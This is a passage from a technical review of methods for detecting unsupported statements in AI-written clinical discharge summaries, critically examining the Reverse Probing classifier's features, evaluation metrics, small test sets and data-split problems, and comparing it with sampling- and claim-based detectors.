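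Two of the five numbers, the length and the cosine similarity, add no information. The length can be calculated from the average and standard deviation, and the cosine similarity from the two lengths and the distance. A decision tree may still benefit from having them, because it can't easily calculate them from the other features.

The summary figures reduce a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in Llama 3.1 8B, to its average, standard deviation and length. This discards most of the information in it. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) point in different directions but have the same average, standard deviation and length. If support corresponds to a direction, as several of the detectors described below assume, the summary figures capture little of it.

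One reason for such compression is that Xiao and colleagues train on only 80 summaries at a time, so a classifier that used every entry could memorize the training examples. *Grounding Probes* found this problem even with 15,090 labeled responses. A simple classifier on the full hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of up to 0.9995 on its training data but 0.801 on new responses. Reducing each hidden state to 512 numbers raised the AUROC on new responses to 0.894. Penalizing large weights more strongly worked slightly better.

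### Neighboring words

In the annotation protocol's example of an unsupported medication change, the marked span "transitioned you to oral oxycodone" includes "you" and "to". Both words are easy to predict and harmless on their own, so a detector can recognize them as part of an error only from the surrounding text.

Reverse Probing averages the probabilities of the tokens on both sides:

neighbor average = (sum of p(t) for the w tokens before and the w tokens after) ÷ 2w

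The window w is 2, 3, 5 or 7 tokens. For example, with w = 2 and invented probabilities, "to" in "transitioned you to oral oxycodone" might have a probability of 0.90, while its four neighbors have probabilities of 0.01, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.22. In "Please return to the emergency department", "to" might also have a probability of 0.90, but its neighbors could average 0.70.

Other features are the standard deviation of the neighbors' probabilities, the difference between the token's probability and their average, that difference divided by the standard deviation, and the share of medical terms in the window. The probabilities all come from the pass with the record, so the average can also be low around a correct but unusually worded statement. Averaging the log-probability gain over the same window would show whether the record had little effect on that whole passage, but the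 published feature list doesn't include this average.

Neighbouring tokens help identify unsupported ones because errors occur in runs. In the machine-written discharge summaries, the spans marked as unsupported average about three tokens, so a token that follows an unsupported one is also unsupported about two times in three. The chance for a token picked at random is one in fifty.

Clinical spans are shorter than those in some other data. Hallucinated spans average about 12 tokens in a set of Mistral 7B answers that Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) use in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. In a three-token clinical span, a window of seven tokens on each side of the middle token contains two other unsupported tokens and twelve supported ones, so the narrower windows should suit the clinical data better.

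A detector can also account for runs of unsupported tokens by labeling the whole sequence together. Ogasa and Arase do this with a conditional random field, a model that scores combinations of adjacent labels, and found it better than labeling each token separately. When Gupta and Buscaldi measured detection of the first token of each error in Mistral's answers, adding a conditional random field raised precision from 0.25 to 0.38 but lowered recall, the share of errors found, from 0.25 to 0.18.

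Half of every neighbor window lies after the token, so the calculation needs a finished summary. While a model is still writing, a warning based on the widest window would have to wait for seven more tokens. The attention that a token receives from later tokens is also unavailable until those tokens are written. Later words are useful because the model predicts them after processing the questionable word. If "metoprolol" fits badly with the record, the next few predictions may reflect this, which partly compensates for the attention and hidden-state features that the model computes too early to do so.

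### Detectors that read the text once

Several recent detectors run the source and the finished text together through an observer, a different model from the one that generated the text, and use the observer's hidden states. They do not include a pass without the source. If such a detector works as well as the two-pass comparison, the pass without the patient's record may be unnecessary.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, train a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at the final full stop. The weights define a single direction along which supported and unsupported sentences differ. They tested it on news summaries in which a GPT-4.1 model had replaced one sentence with either a correct sentence or one containing an invented detail. With a 9-billion-parameter observer model, F1 was 0.97 on one set and 0.99 on another.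 They also wrote a test called ContraTales, with stories that end in a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. On this test, F1 was 0.75 with the same observer and 0.84 with a 27-billion-parameter one.

The near-perfect results on news probably overstate the method's accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues warn that details invented on request may have recognizable patterns that natural errors lack. The direction may also partly measure repetition. When they applied the detector to a million passages of unrelated text, those it rated most "supported" consistently contained repeated phrases or formulaic language. A discharge summary that copies "breast cancer" from the sentence about the patient's mother could be rated as supported for the same reason.

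Their study also tested an attention-based detector, Lookback Lens, which came within 5 to 8 points of the hidden-state detector on the news summaries but scored only 0.48 on ContraTales. When they traced the hidden-state detector's score back to individual attention heads, the contributions fluctuated around zero, and the heads that contributed most differed between datasets. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately, contributed much more consistently.

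*Grounding Probes* averages the hidden states from a middle layer of the observer model over all tokens of a response. A classifier that instead used only the last position before the response was close to guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.52, because the observer had not yet read the response. Summaries were the hardest of the three kinds of response, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.838 depending on the observer. On summaries from another benchmark, the range fell to 0.643 to 0.704. The paper makes no claims about medical text, and the detector gives only one score per response, so it can't identify which words are unsupported.

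Gupta and Buscaldi tried to detect the individual words where errors began in Mistral 7B's answers. The best classifier using SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, did this slightly better than the best one using Mistral's own hidden states. Their areas under the precision–recall curve were 0.242 and 0.221, while random flagging would score 0.005. But the test included only 57 errors, each classifier was trained only once, and the two simplest classifiers did better with Mistral's states. The result supports using a reader model that didn't write the text, but it is weak evidence about summaries because the study tested answers to questions.

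Results from these detectors suggest that when the source is in the input, hidden states already contain much of the evidence about whether a statement is supported. They don't show that the pass without the record is useless. The strongest results are for whole sentences or responses, often from detectors trained on far more examples than the 200 annotated discharge summaries provide. None of the studies compares one pass with two on clinical summaries. Reverse Probing also doesn't show whether the pass without the record helps, because even its smallest feature set includes three features from the two-pass comparison.

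Xiao and colleagues could test this by retraining their classifier without those features. Skipping the pass without the record would save little computation in any case. With a record of 900 tokens and a summary of 170, that pass processes only about 14 percent of all the tokens, so even a modest gain in accuracy would justify running it.

### Detecting an error and correcting it inside the model

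If hidden states reveal an error, changing them might prevent it. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Readable but Not Controllable*, using three medical language models and one general model that answered medical questions. They counted wrong answers as hallucinations and had no patient record for comparison. They trained a classifier on the activity of individual neurons, the units in a layer's feed-forward part, around the start of the answer. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.767 and 0.863.

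A random selection of 500 of the layer's more than 11,000 neurons gave 0.763 to 0.859, so the information was not confined to a few neurons. Part of the accuracy may come from recognizing the type of question. Vankadaru and colleagues combined four question sets, and the model Meditron-7B's share of wrong answers ranged from 5 percent in one set to 74 percent in another. A classifier that only recognized the set would therefore do well on the mixture. Within the set of US medical licensing questions, the AUROC for Meditron was only 0.582.

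They then changed the activity of the neurons most closely associated with wrong answers, and also shifted the whole layer along directions that separated wrong from right answers. In 16 combinations of model and question set, these targeted changes never did significantly better than control changes such as altering random neurons. Some combinations had fewer than 50 wrong answers in the test data, too few to detect a small effect. They also changed only one layer at a time, so changing several layers together might work better.

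O'Neill and colleagues changed how often a small model hallucinated by pushing its hidden state along their direction as it began to write news summaries. Pushing towards "unsupported" produced hallucinations in 86 percent of summaries, and pushing the other way reduced this to 35 percent. But the push that reduced hallucination also raised the rate of repetition to 84 percent, so it mostly replaced hallucination with repetition.

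Neither approach would fix an existing discharge summary. Altering the reader model's hidden states doesn't change the summary's text, so an invented dose stays there until someone corrects it.

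## The trained classifier and its measured accuracy

Reverse Probing computes between 93 and 886 numbers for every token of a summary. A classifier trained on the annotated summaries combines them into one score.

### From features to flags

Xiao and colleagues train two classifiers, XGBoost and CatBoost, which both build decision trees one after another. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests to a token's features, such as whether the log-probability gain is below 0.1 and then whether p(t) is below 0.2. The results determine a number that the program adds to the token's total. The program builds each new tree to correct the errors remaining after the earlier ones. It then converts the final total x into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x).

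| Word | Starting value | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "metoprolol" | −2.54 | +1.20 | +0.90 | +0.60 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| "of" | −2.54 | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.30 | −3.74 | 0.02 |

The numbers are invented, and a real classifier of this kind usually adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees. The starting value of −2.54 corresponds to a score of 0.073, the share of unsupported tokens in the doctor-written set. CatBoost differs from XGBoost mainly in that it applies the same test at every branch of a given level, which keeps its trees simpler. The two performed about equally well, while a third tree program, LightGBM, performed worse throughout in the first version of the paper.

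Logistic regression is the usual simpler alternative. It multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and applies the same formula, so increasing a feature moves the score in the same direction for every token. This works badly for some of these features, such as the normalized gain, which can be higher for a stock phrase than for a fact that the record supplied. A tree can split on p(t) first and use the normalized gain only where p(t) is not already close to 1. With logistic regression, someone would have to build that combination into the features by hand, but logistic regression is less prone to overfitting a small training set.

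The program flags every token whose score reaches a threshold, marking it for a reviewer. In a sample output from the paper, "hepatorenal" (referring to kidney failure caused by liver disease) scores 0.95, "hospitalization" 0.56 and "blood" 0.45. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first two, and a threshold of 0.4 would flag all three. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

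Xiao and colleagues use 80 percent of the summaries for training and 20 percent for testing, and keep all tokens of a summary in the same set. If they had divided the tokens at random, neighboring words of one invented phrase would have ended up in both sets. The classifier could then have recognized the phrase without learning anything general.

### Precision, recall and rare errors

F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of unsupported tokens found) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). All three depend on the threshold, but AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds.

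Suppose a detector ranks ten tokens by score, and the three unsupported ones come first, third and sixth. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold is just low enough to catch the first unsupported token, 2/3 when it is just low enough to catch the second, and 3/6 when it is just low enough to catch the third. The average of these values, 0.72, is the usual estimate of AUPRC. A random ranking would score about 0.3, the share of tokens that are unsupported.

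AUROC would be 0.81 here, because the unsupported token scores higher in 17 of the 21 possible pairs. Adding ninety harmless tokens, such as "the" and "of", at the bottom of the ranking would raise AUROC to 0.99, because every unsupported token scores higher than all of them. AUPRC would stay at 0.72, and a reviewer working down the list would notice no difference. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis, includes a case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32.

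Reverse Probing's results show the same gap. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader model and XGBoost as the classifier, AUROC was 0.897 on the doctor-written set and 0.937 on the machine-written set, which alone would suggest that the machine-written set was easier. But AUPRC was lower on that set, at 0.212 compared with 0.511 on the doctor-written set.

Xiao and colleagues write that AUROC is inflated because supported tokens dominate it. More precisely, a given AUROC means less when errors are rare. For example, a detector that finds 70 percent of unsupported tokens and wrongly flags 5 percent of supported ones is at the same point on the ROC curve in both rows below.

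| Per 10,000 tokens | Unsupported | Found | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-written set (7.33% unsupported) | 733 | 513 | 463 | 53% | 0.60 |
| Machine-written set (2.05% unsupported) | 205 | 144 | 490 | 23% | 0.34 |

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common claim that AUPRC is generally a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. They show that AUPRC can favor improvements in subgroups where positive labels are more frequent. In the machine-written set, the Llama 2 summaries are such a subgroup. A detector that got better at detecting Llama 2's mistakes could therefore gain more AUPRC than one that got better at detecting GPT-4's, although GPT-4 is closer to the models that hospitals use now.

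AUPRC is still preferable here for a practical reason. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that when two detectors' curves cross, AUPRC favors the one that does better at the top of the ranking, and a reviewer with three minutes will only look at the top. The same paper warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, both of which are true of the discharge summaries.

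### Results with six reader models

The table gives the results for the largest feature set, and each figure comes from whichever classifier did better on that measure. A random detector would have an AUPRC of 0.073 on the doctor-written set and 0.021 on the machine-written set.

| Reader model | AUPRC, doctor-written | F1, doctor-written | AUPRC, machine-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.602 | 0.552 | 0.307 |
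| BioMistral-7B | 0.548 | 0.481 | 0.281 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.477 | 0.225 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.503 | 0.465 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.194 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.360 | 0.401 | 0.216 |

If precision and recall were equal, Mistral-7B's F1 of 0.552 would mean that the detector finds 55 percent of the unsupported tokens and 45 percent of its flags are wrong. F1 was lower on the machine-written set, at 0.310 with BioMistral-7B, 0.312 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.315 with OpenBioLLM-8B, and 0.296 and 0.303 with the two 70B models. At an F1 of 0.31, again assuming equal precision and recall, the detector would find about one of the three or four unsupported tokens in a typical summary and wrongly flag two or three others.

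The best AUPRC is 8 times the chance level on the doctor-written set and 15 times on the machine-written set. By this comparison the method does better on the machine-written set, where errors are rarer, even though its flags are less reliable there.

Xiao and colleagues compared Reverse Probing with eight existing methods that they adapted to the task. On the doctor-written set, Reverse Probing reached an AUPRC of 0.602 with Mistral-7B, compared with 0.092 for the strongest baseline. Across the six reader models, Reverse Probing's AUPRC was 2.9 to 6.6 times that of the strongest baseline. The advantage was much smaller on the machine-written set, where Reverse Probing's best AUPRC was 0.307, compared with 0.207 for the strongest baseline, and the ratios ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1.

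Even that lead depends on the feature set. With 93 or 120 features, Mistral-7B's AUPRC on the machine-written set was between 0.180 and 0.196, below the baseline's 0.207.

The paper's summary table doesn't fully match its detailed one. The summary table gives Llama 3.1 8B an AUPRC of 0.276 on the machine-written set, but the detailed table shows that this result used 204 features and that the largest feature set reached only 0.225. According to the paper, the summary table shows the best feature set for each model, so the entry is legitimate, but it should not be included in a comparison of models that all use the largest feature set. For OpenBioLLM-70B, the summary table lists 0.207, while the detailed table lists a higher value, 0.216.

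The first of these differences also reflects how unstable the machine-written results are. For Llama 3.1 8B, combining two classifiers with four feature sets produced eight AUPRCs, from 0.148 to 0.276, with an average of 0.199. Picking the highest of eight results on the same test data selects partly for luck. On the doctor-written set, the same eight combinations scored between 0.473 and 0.514, so the choice matters much less.

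### Which features carried the weight

XGBoost measures a feature's importance by how much the splits that use it reduce the classifier's errors. CatBoost measures how much the score changes on average when the feature's value changes. The energy difference ranked first by both measures. In CatBoost, it accounted for an average of 5.12 percent of the total importance, and the average probability of the five tokens on either side ranked second at 2.67 percent. If all 454 features were equally important, each would account for 0.22 percent.

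The first version of the paper named medical knowledge as one of two dominant kinds of signal. The revised version nearly reverses this finding, because the tags that identify drugs, diseases and other medical terms did not rank among CatBoost's top 20 features in any of the 48 combinations of reader model, dataset and feature set. Drug names and diagnoses make up a large part of the marked errors, but supported ones are common too, so identifying a word as a drug name does little to show whether the record supports it.

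In the first version's analysis, neighboring words had the most weight in the doctor-written set, while the changes in energy and probability were more prominent in the machine-written set. Xiao and colleagues infer that a model's errors depend more on how the record shifts the predictions. The marked spans in the doctor-written set may also be longer, which would make neighboring words more informative.

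A feature's importance score doesn't show how well the classifier would perform without it. If two features carry similar information, the classifier may split the importance between them or assign it all to one, and removing that one might not reduce performance. XGBoost's AUPRCs for the four feature sets, measured on the doctor-written set, give more direct evidence.

| Reader model | 93 features | 120 features | 204 features | Largest set |
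|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.465 | 0.482 | 0.489 | 0.602 |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.430 | 0.437 | 0.456 | 0.548 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.474 | 0.473 | 0.476 | 0.511 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.442 | 0.442 | 0.460 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.323 | 0.393 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.313 | 0.350 |

The step from 120 to 204 features adds most of the comparisons between the passes with and without the record, including the log-probability gain and the divergences, along with some attention features. AUPRC rose by only 0.003 to 0.020. The last step raised it by 0.035 to 0.113, and Xiao and colleagues attribute that increase in features entirely to covering more layers, which means hidden states and attention from the pass with the record. (The groups they list for the 454-feature set add up to only 408, so 46 features remain unidentified.)

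Most of the accuracy gained over the smallest feature set therefore seems to come from features that need only a single pass. Comparing the model's responses with and without the record may still be essential, because the energy difference, which is in all four sets, ranks first among all features. But this classifier appears to get most of the comparison's benefit from the three comparison features in the smallest set, and the more elaborate ones add little.

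### Why larger and biomedical reader models did worse

The two 70B models had the lowest AUPRCs on both datasets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that large models are overconfident in every context, which would leave less difference between supported and unsupported words. They also suggest that the relevant signals are spread over more layers, so a fixed sample of layers misses some of them.

The second explanation fits the results poorly. The largest feature set for the 70B models includes the hidden states of all 80 layers, though it samples only a few attention heads, and these models still performed much worse than the smaller ones. Overfitting is also possible with 886 features and only 80 training summaries, but the 70B models were already far behind when they used the same 93 features as the others.

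The overconfidence explanation is easier to test. If it is right, the changes in energy and entropy should vary less from token to token in the 70B models, which anyone with the extracted features could check in minutes. Greater medical knowledge could also be the cause, because it lowers the gain for the usual treatments and so makes supported words look more like unsupported ones.

The same argument might explain the biomedical models' results, which Xiao and colleagues also attribute to overconfidence, this time in medical content. The evidence for any effect is thin, though. BioMistral-7B did worse than Mistral-7B on both datasets, by 0.054 and 0.026. With the largest feature set, OpenBioLLM-8B was 0.011 behind Llama 3.1 8B on the doctor-written dataset but 0.065 ahead on the machine-written one. Differences of this size may be due to chance.

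### How few errors the test contains

A set of 20 summaries drawn from the 100 doctor-written ones contains, on average, about 57 marked spans in total, and a set of 20 machine-written summaries contains about 23. If a detector found 60 percent of the spans, the 95 percent margin of error from sampling alone would be about 13 percentage points for the doctor-written set and 20 for the machine-written set.

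Cross-validation would reduce the problem. In the usual five-fold version, researchers divide the data into five parts and test on each part after training on the other four, so every summary is tested once. Xiao and colleagues describe an 80/20 split and then five-fold cross-validation "on test sets", which could mean several things. If they meant the usual procedure, the scores rest on all 286 and 114 spans. If they divided a 20-summary test set into five, each part would have four summaries. The results don't include the standard deviations that would settle the question.

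The F1 scores themselves contain a clue. F1 can also be written as

F1 = 2 × correct flags / (all flags + all unsupported tokens)

and with a small test set only certain fractions are possible. For the five reader models other than Mistral-7B, the detailed table has 40 F1 scores on the machine-written set. Every one equals such a fraction, to four decimal places, with a denominator of at most 123. For example, 0.4082 is 20/49, 0.3146 is 28/89 and 0.2276 is 28/123. Only about a quarter of all four-digit decimals can be written this way, so 40 out of 40 is hardly an accident, and averages over five folds would not produce the pattern. The scores on this set most likely come from a single test split with at most a few dozen unsupported tokens.

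The test data has only 30 unsupported tokens, so a single token can change the scores a great deal. The highest F1 on the machine-written set for these five models is 0.4082. If it comes from 10 correct flags (2 × 10/49), one more correct flag would raise it to 0.44 (2 × 11/50). AUPRC is just as sensitive, because an unsupported token that happens to get the highest score adds 1/30, or 0.033, which is more than the chance level of 0.021. This may be why Token Entropy, one of the baselines, had an AUPRC of 0.037 with BioMistral-7B although its AUROC of 0.442 was worse than guessing.

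### Five summaries of each patient

The machine-written set has a further problem, because it contains five summaries for each of 20 patients. Xiao and colleagues split the data by summary and report no grouping by patient. A test summary has no counterpart in the training data only if the patient's other four summaries are also in the test set. With a random 80/20 split, the probability of that is

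(19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.001

so about 99.9 percent of test summaries would share a patient with the training set.

The five summaries retell the same Brief Hospital Course, often in similar words. If both versions of Llama 2 wrongly stated that a patient went home with a drain, the classifier could be trained on the word "drain" in one summary and tested on it in the other, with nearly the same features. Its training data would also include most of the patient's supported facts, correctly labeled. In a hospital, every patient would be new to the classifier. The doctor-written set has one summary per record, so its results don't have this weakness.

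The classifier could also exploit differences between the models that wrote the summaries. Based on the counts that Hegselmann and colleagues give, Llama 2 wrote 29 percent of the words in the machine-written set but 73 percent of the marked spans. If spans are equally long in both models' summaries, a detector that recognized only which model wrote each summary, and gave all of Llama 2's words the same high score and all of GPT-4's words the same low one, would have an AUROC of about 0.72. Its AUPRC would be about 0.04, twice the chance level, without any information about which words are wrong. Features such as word frequency and the size of the hidden states may well differ between the two models' texts, but nobody has tested whether the classifier relies on these differences.

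The order of the published file can also skew the test set. Hegselmann and colleagues arranged the file by model, and the last 20 of its 100 lines are the summaries by GPT-4 with cleaned examples. A program that held out the last fifth without shuffling would test only on these summaries, which contain 8 marked spans and cover patients who all appear in the training data too. The small denominators of the F1 scores are consistent with such a split but don't prove it.

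Keeping all five summaries of a patient on the same side of the training/test split would solve the first problem, but would leave only four patients for testing. Training on the doctor-written set and testing on the machine-written one would be more informative. The test could then include all 20 patients, and the classifier could not learn patterns in Llama 2's writing during training.

### Baselines built for other tasks

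In the first version of the paper, Xiao and colleagues report the following AUPRCs with BioMistral-7B as the reader model.

| Method | Doctor-written | Machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| Token Entropy | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Semantic Energy | 0.081 | 0.044 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.087 | 0.105 |
| Sliding Window Entropy | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Decomposing Uncertainty | 0.083 | 0.132 |
| SE Probes | 0.131 | 0.108 |
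| Uncertainty Aware Heads | 0.081 | 0.058 |
| Attention Chain | 0.087 | 0.039 |
| Reverse Probing | 0.548 | 0.281 |

Most of the baselines barely beat the chance level of 0.073 on the doctor-written set, and Token Entropy falls below it. These baselines were developed for a different problem, estimating a model's uncertainty about an answer it has just generated. Semantic Entropy, for instance, has the reader model explain each sentence ten times and measures how much the explanations differ in meaning. A sentence about a home dose of metoprolol is easy to explain whether or not the patient takes the drug. The method also gives each sentence a single score, so it can't score "mild" and "pneumonia" separately.

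The bigger difference is that Reverse Probing is trained on expert labels from 80 summaries of the same kind as the test summaries. Of the eight baselines, only SE Probes trains a classifier as part of the adaptation, and that classifier learns to predict Semantic Entropy scores, not the expert labels. The comparison therefore shows that a detector trained on these labels beats methods that were not. It is unclear how much of the lead comes from Reverse Probing's features. Training the same XGBoost classifier on the eight baseline scores would help separate the effect of the features from the effect of training on expert labels.

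The eight baselines leave out two obvious competitors. One is an entailment model, which predicts whether one text implies another. The other is a prompted judge, a language model that reads the record and the summary and lists the unsupported phrases. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) applies such judges to annotated discharge instructions from the same source. One of its set-ups uses language models as a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a general fact-checker, and a lead reviewer keeps only the spans that at least two of them flagged. Comparing Reverse Probing with judges like these on the same test summaries would be a much harder test than comparing it with the eight baselines.

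The published figures don't allow that comparison. GPT-4's best F1 on the doctor-written summaries, about 0.20 in the 2024 study, is far below Reverse Probing's 0.552, but the two studies scored their detectors differently, and GPT-4 is an old model that had no training on the labels. The annotators' F1 of 0.479 isn't comparable either, because it measures their agreement with each other, while Reverse Probing was scored against the final labels. Against those labels, the two annotators would score about 0.77 and 0.84, counted by span.

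### How scoring rules change the result

Two studies from October 2026 examine how much a detector's score depends on the rule for matching its flags to the annotators' spans. The table shows how two possible answers score under four such rules. Both answers are for the protocol's example sentence, "After the surgery, we transitioned you to oral oxycodone", in which the marked span starts at "transitioned".

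| Rule | Detector flags only "oxycodone" | Detector flags the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact span | 0 | 0 |
| Word-level F1 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence-level F1 | 1 | 1 |

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, propose Span Coverage F1, which counts a flag as correct if it lies entirely inside a marked span. They show that the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the labels and the metric use characters, words, entities or sentences.

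A test with real annotators used 154 English answers from Mu-SHROOM, a collection that keeps each annotator's marks separate. One annotator's marks served as the detector's output, and the truth was either the text that most of the other annotators had marked or all the text that any of them had marked.

| Metric | Marked by most | Marked by any | One character flagged per span |
|---|---|---|---|
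| Exact span F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.057 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 | 1.000 |

When the ground truth was broader, Span Coverage F1 rose and the other two scores fell, although the marks being tested were the same. The last column shows a weakness of the new metric, which gives a perfect score to a detector that flags only one character in each span. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting the metric with a measure of overlap.

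Reverse Probing scores its detector token by token, which gives long errors more weight. An invented procedure whose name takes ten tokens counts ten times as much as an invented "mild", regardless of the danger to the patient. Because a reviewer needs only one flag to look at a phrase, two other measures would better reflect practical use. These are the share of marked spans in which the detector flags at least one token and the number of false alarms per summary. Xiao and colleagues could compute both from their existing output.

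Huang and Lane (2026) make this kind of count for a prompted judge in *SHAM-Bench*. They combined 6,461 texts with marked spans from six existing datasets, covering summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. GPT-5-mini, prompted to list unsupported spans, had an average F1 of 0.498, but its answers overlapped with 74.9 percent of all marked spans. Many of its apparent errors were disagreements about where a span begins or ends. GPT-5.4 sorted the spans that GPT-5-mini had missed entirely and attributed 64 percent of them, the largest group, to mistakes in the human labels, but no person checked this sorting.

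An F1 of 0.498 in SHAM-Bench is not comparable with Reverse Probing's 0.552 because the two papers calculate F1 differently. Xiao and colleagues pool the tokens of all summaries before computing F1, whereas Huang and Lane compute it for each text and average the results. Huang and Lane's figures for texts without any marked span imply that a detector gets full credit for flagging nothing in those texts. If half of the test summaries had no errors, a program that never flagged a word would score 0.5 with per-text averaging and 0 with pooling.

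SHAM-Bench also suggests that a trained detector may do worse on data unlike its training data. A Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth's annotations had an F1 of 0.835 on RAGTruth's own news summaries. On summaries from two other collections it scored 0.323 and 0.357, behind the prompted GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.387 and 0.514. The trained model had learned the low error rate of its training data and flagged too little elsewhere. Huang and Lane tested no detectors that use a model's internal signals, so the size of the drop may not carry over to Reverse Probing. Its classifier can still be expected to do worse on other data, because every summary used to train or test it describes patients of a single Boston hospital and was labeled by the same two annotators.

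## Checking a summary by generating text, and how the two approaches differ

Reverse Probing checks the finished summary without generating any text. Many other detectors have a language model write further summaries, questions, claims or verdicts, and use these to check the original summary. These methods differ a good deal, as the example of a single medication claim shows.

Suppose the record contains "type 2 diabetes, on metformin" without a dose, but the summary includes the instruction "take metformin 1000 mg twice a day". This example is based on one from Hegselmann and colleagues, whose fine-tuned Llama 2 added this dose when it summarized an invented patient's record. The dose is common, so the sentence doesn't look wrong.

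### Sampling several outputs and measuring disagreement

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, assume that a model will repeat what it learned well in training, while invented details will vary between attempts. They give the model the same request 20 more times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and compare each sentence of the original text with each new version. In their most accurate variant, they ask a language model whether the new version supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score.

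To check the metformin sentence, a program would generate 20 new summaries from the same record. If 4 of them contain the same dose and 16 give another dose or none, the score is 16/20, or 0.80, and the sentence looks invented. But if this dose appeared many times in the model's training data, the model might write it in 18 of the 20 summaries. The score would then be 0.10, and the sentence would pass the check.

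A variant that needs less computation replaces the prompt with an entailment model, which classifies pairs of texts as support, contradiction or neutral. Manakul and colleagues use only the support and contradiction categories. This works well for biographies, where invented dates and jobs contradict each other, but poorly for the metformin sentence, because a new summary that reads "continue your metformin" neither supports nor contradicts the dose.

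On 238 biographical passages by GPT-3, the prompt variant found sentences with errors with an AUPRC of 0.934, but random flagging would score 0.730 because 73 percent of the sentences contained errors. In an experiment more relevant to discharge summaries, Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with a reference text, the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The AUPRC for finding entirely wrong sentences, in passages that were not wrong throughout, rose from 0.53 to 0.65, where chance is 0.30. A hospital always has a reference text, the patient's record. Asking once whether the record supports a sentence therefore takes less computation than asking about 20 samples, and is probably more accurate.

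In the same study, the average log-probability of a sentence was a weaker signal when the reader model had not written the text. It gave an AUPRC of 0.832 under GPT-3, which wrote the passages, but only 0.754, barely above chance, under LLaMA-30B. Manakul and colleagues suggest that an ordinary word can have a low probability merely because the second model would have phrased the sentence differently. The two-pass comparison should suffer less from this, because unusual wording lowers the probability both with and without the record, and much of the effect cancels when the two are compared.

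#### Semantic entropy

Two sampled answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) therefore groups answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. The entropy of the group sizes is zero if all answers fall in one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

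For longer texts, their program splits the text into factual claims and has a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three times, and the program computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. For a discharge summary, a question might be "What dose of metformin should the patient take?", and the prompt would include the record. The answers below are invented.

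| Three new answers | Group sizes, including the summary's own claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "500 mg twice a day", "1 g twice daily", "no dose recorded" | 2, 1, 1 | 1.04 |
| "1000 mg twice a day", three times | 4 | 0 |
| "no dose recorded", three times | 3, 1 | 0.56 |

The method misses the error in the second row. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect what they call confabulations (errors that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed), and they state that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. In the third row, the model has read the record correctly every time and its answers contradict the summary's claim, yet the entropy is lower than in the first row, where its answers were inconsistent. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers agree with each other, but checking a summary written by a doctor or another model requires comparing the answers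 with the summary.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy. The models gave short answers to general questions and had no source text to consult. As a baseline, Xiao and colleagues used a version that compares ten explanations of each sentence. The procedure with claims and questions would have been closer to what Farquhar and colleagues do with long texts and would have tested the dose directly. The choice to compare explanations instead may partly account for the baseline's low scores.

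### Splitting a summary into claims

In claim-by-claim verification, a model breaks the summary into short statements that each contain one fact, and a second step tests each statement against the record. The metformin sentence becomes three claims: the patient takes metformin, the dose is 1000 mg, and the patient takes it twice a day. The record supports only the first. Checking the claims separately shows that the drug is correct but the dose is invented, which a single score for the whole sentence would not show.

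BN, Shing and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, tested several versions of this on notes that summarize conversations between doctors and patients. For one test set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the conversation transcripts to remove facts that were still in the summaries, such as a patient's knee pain. Medical scribes checked the 570 altered transcripts. The other test set consists of errors that four language models made without being told to, which scribes labeled.

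The table gives the correlation between each method's score and the number of errors per summary.

| Method | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| FENICE, a general detector based on claims and entailment | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| AlignScore, a general entailment detector | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| One prompt that asks for the number of errors | 0.34 | 0.19 |
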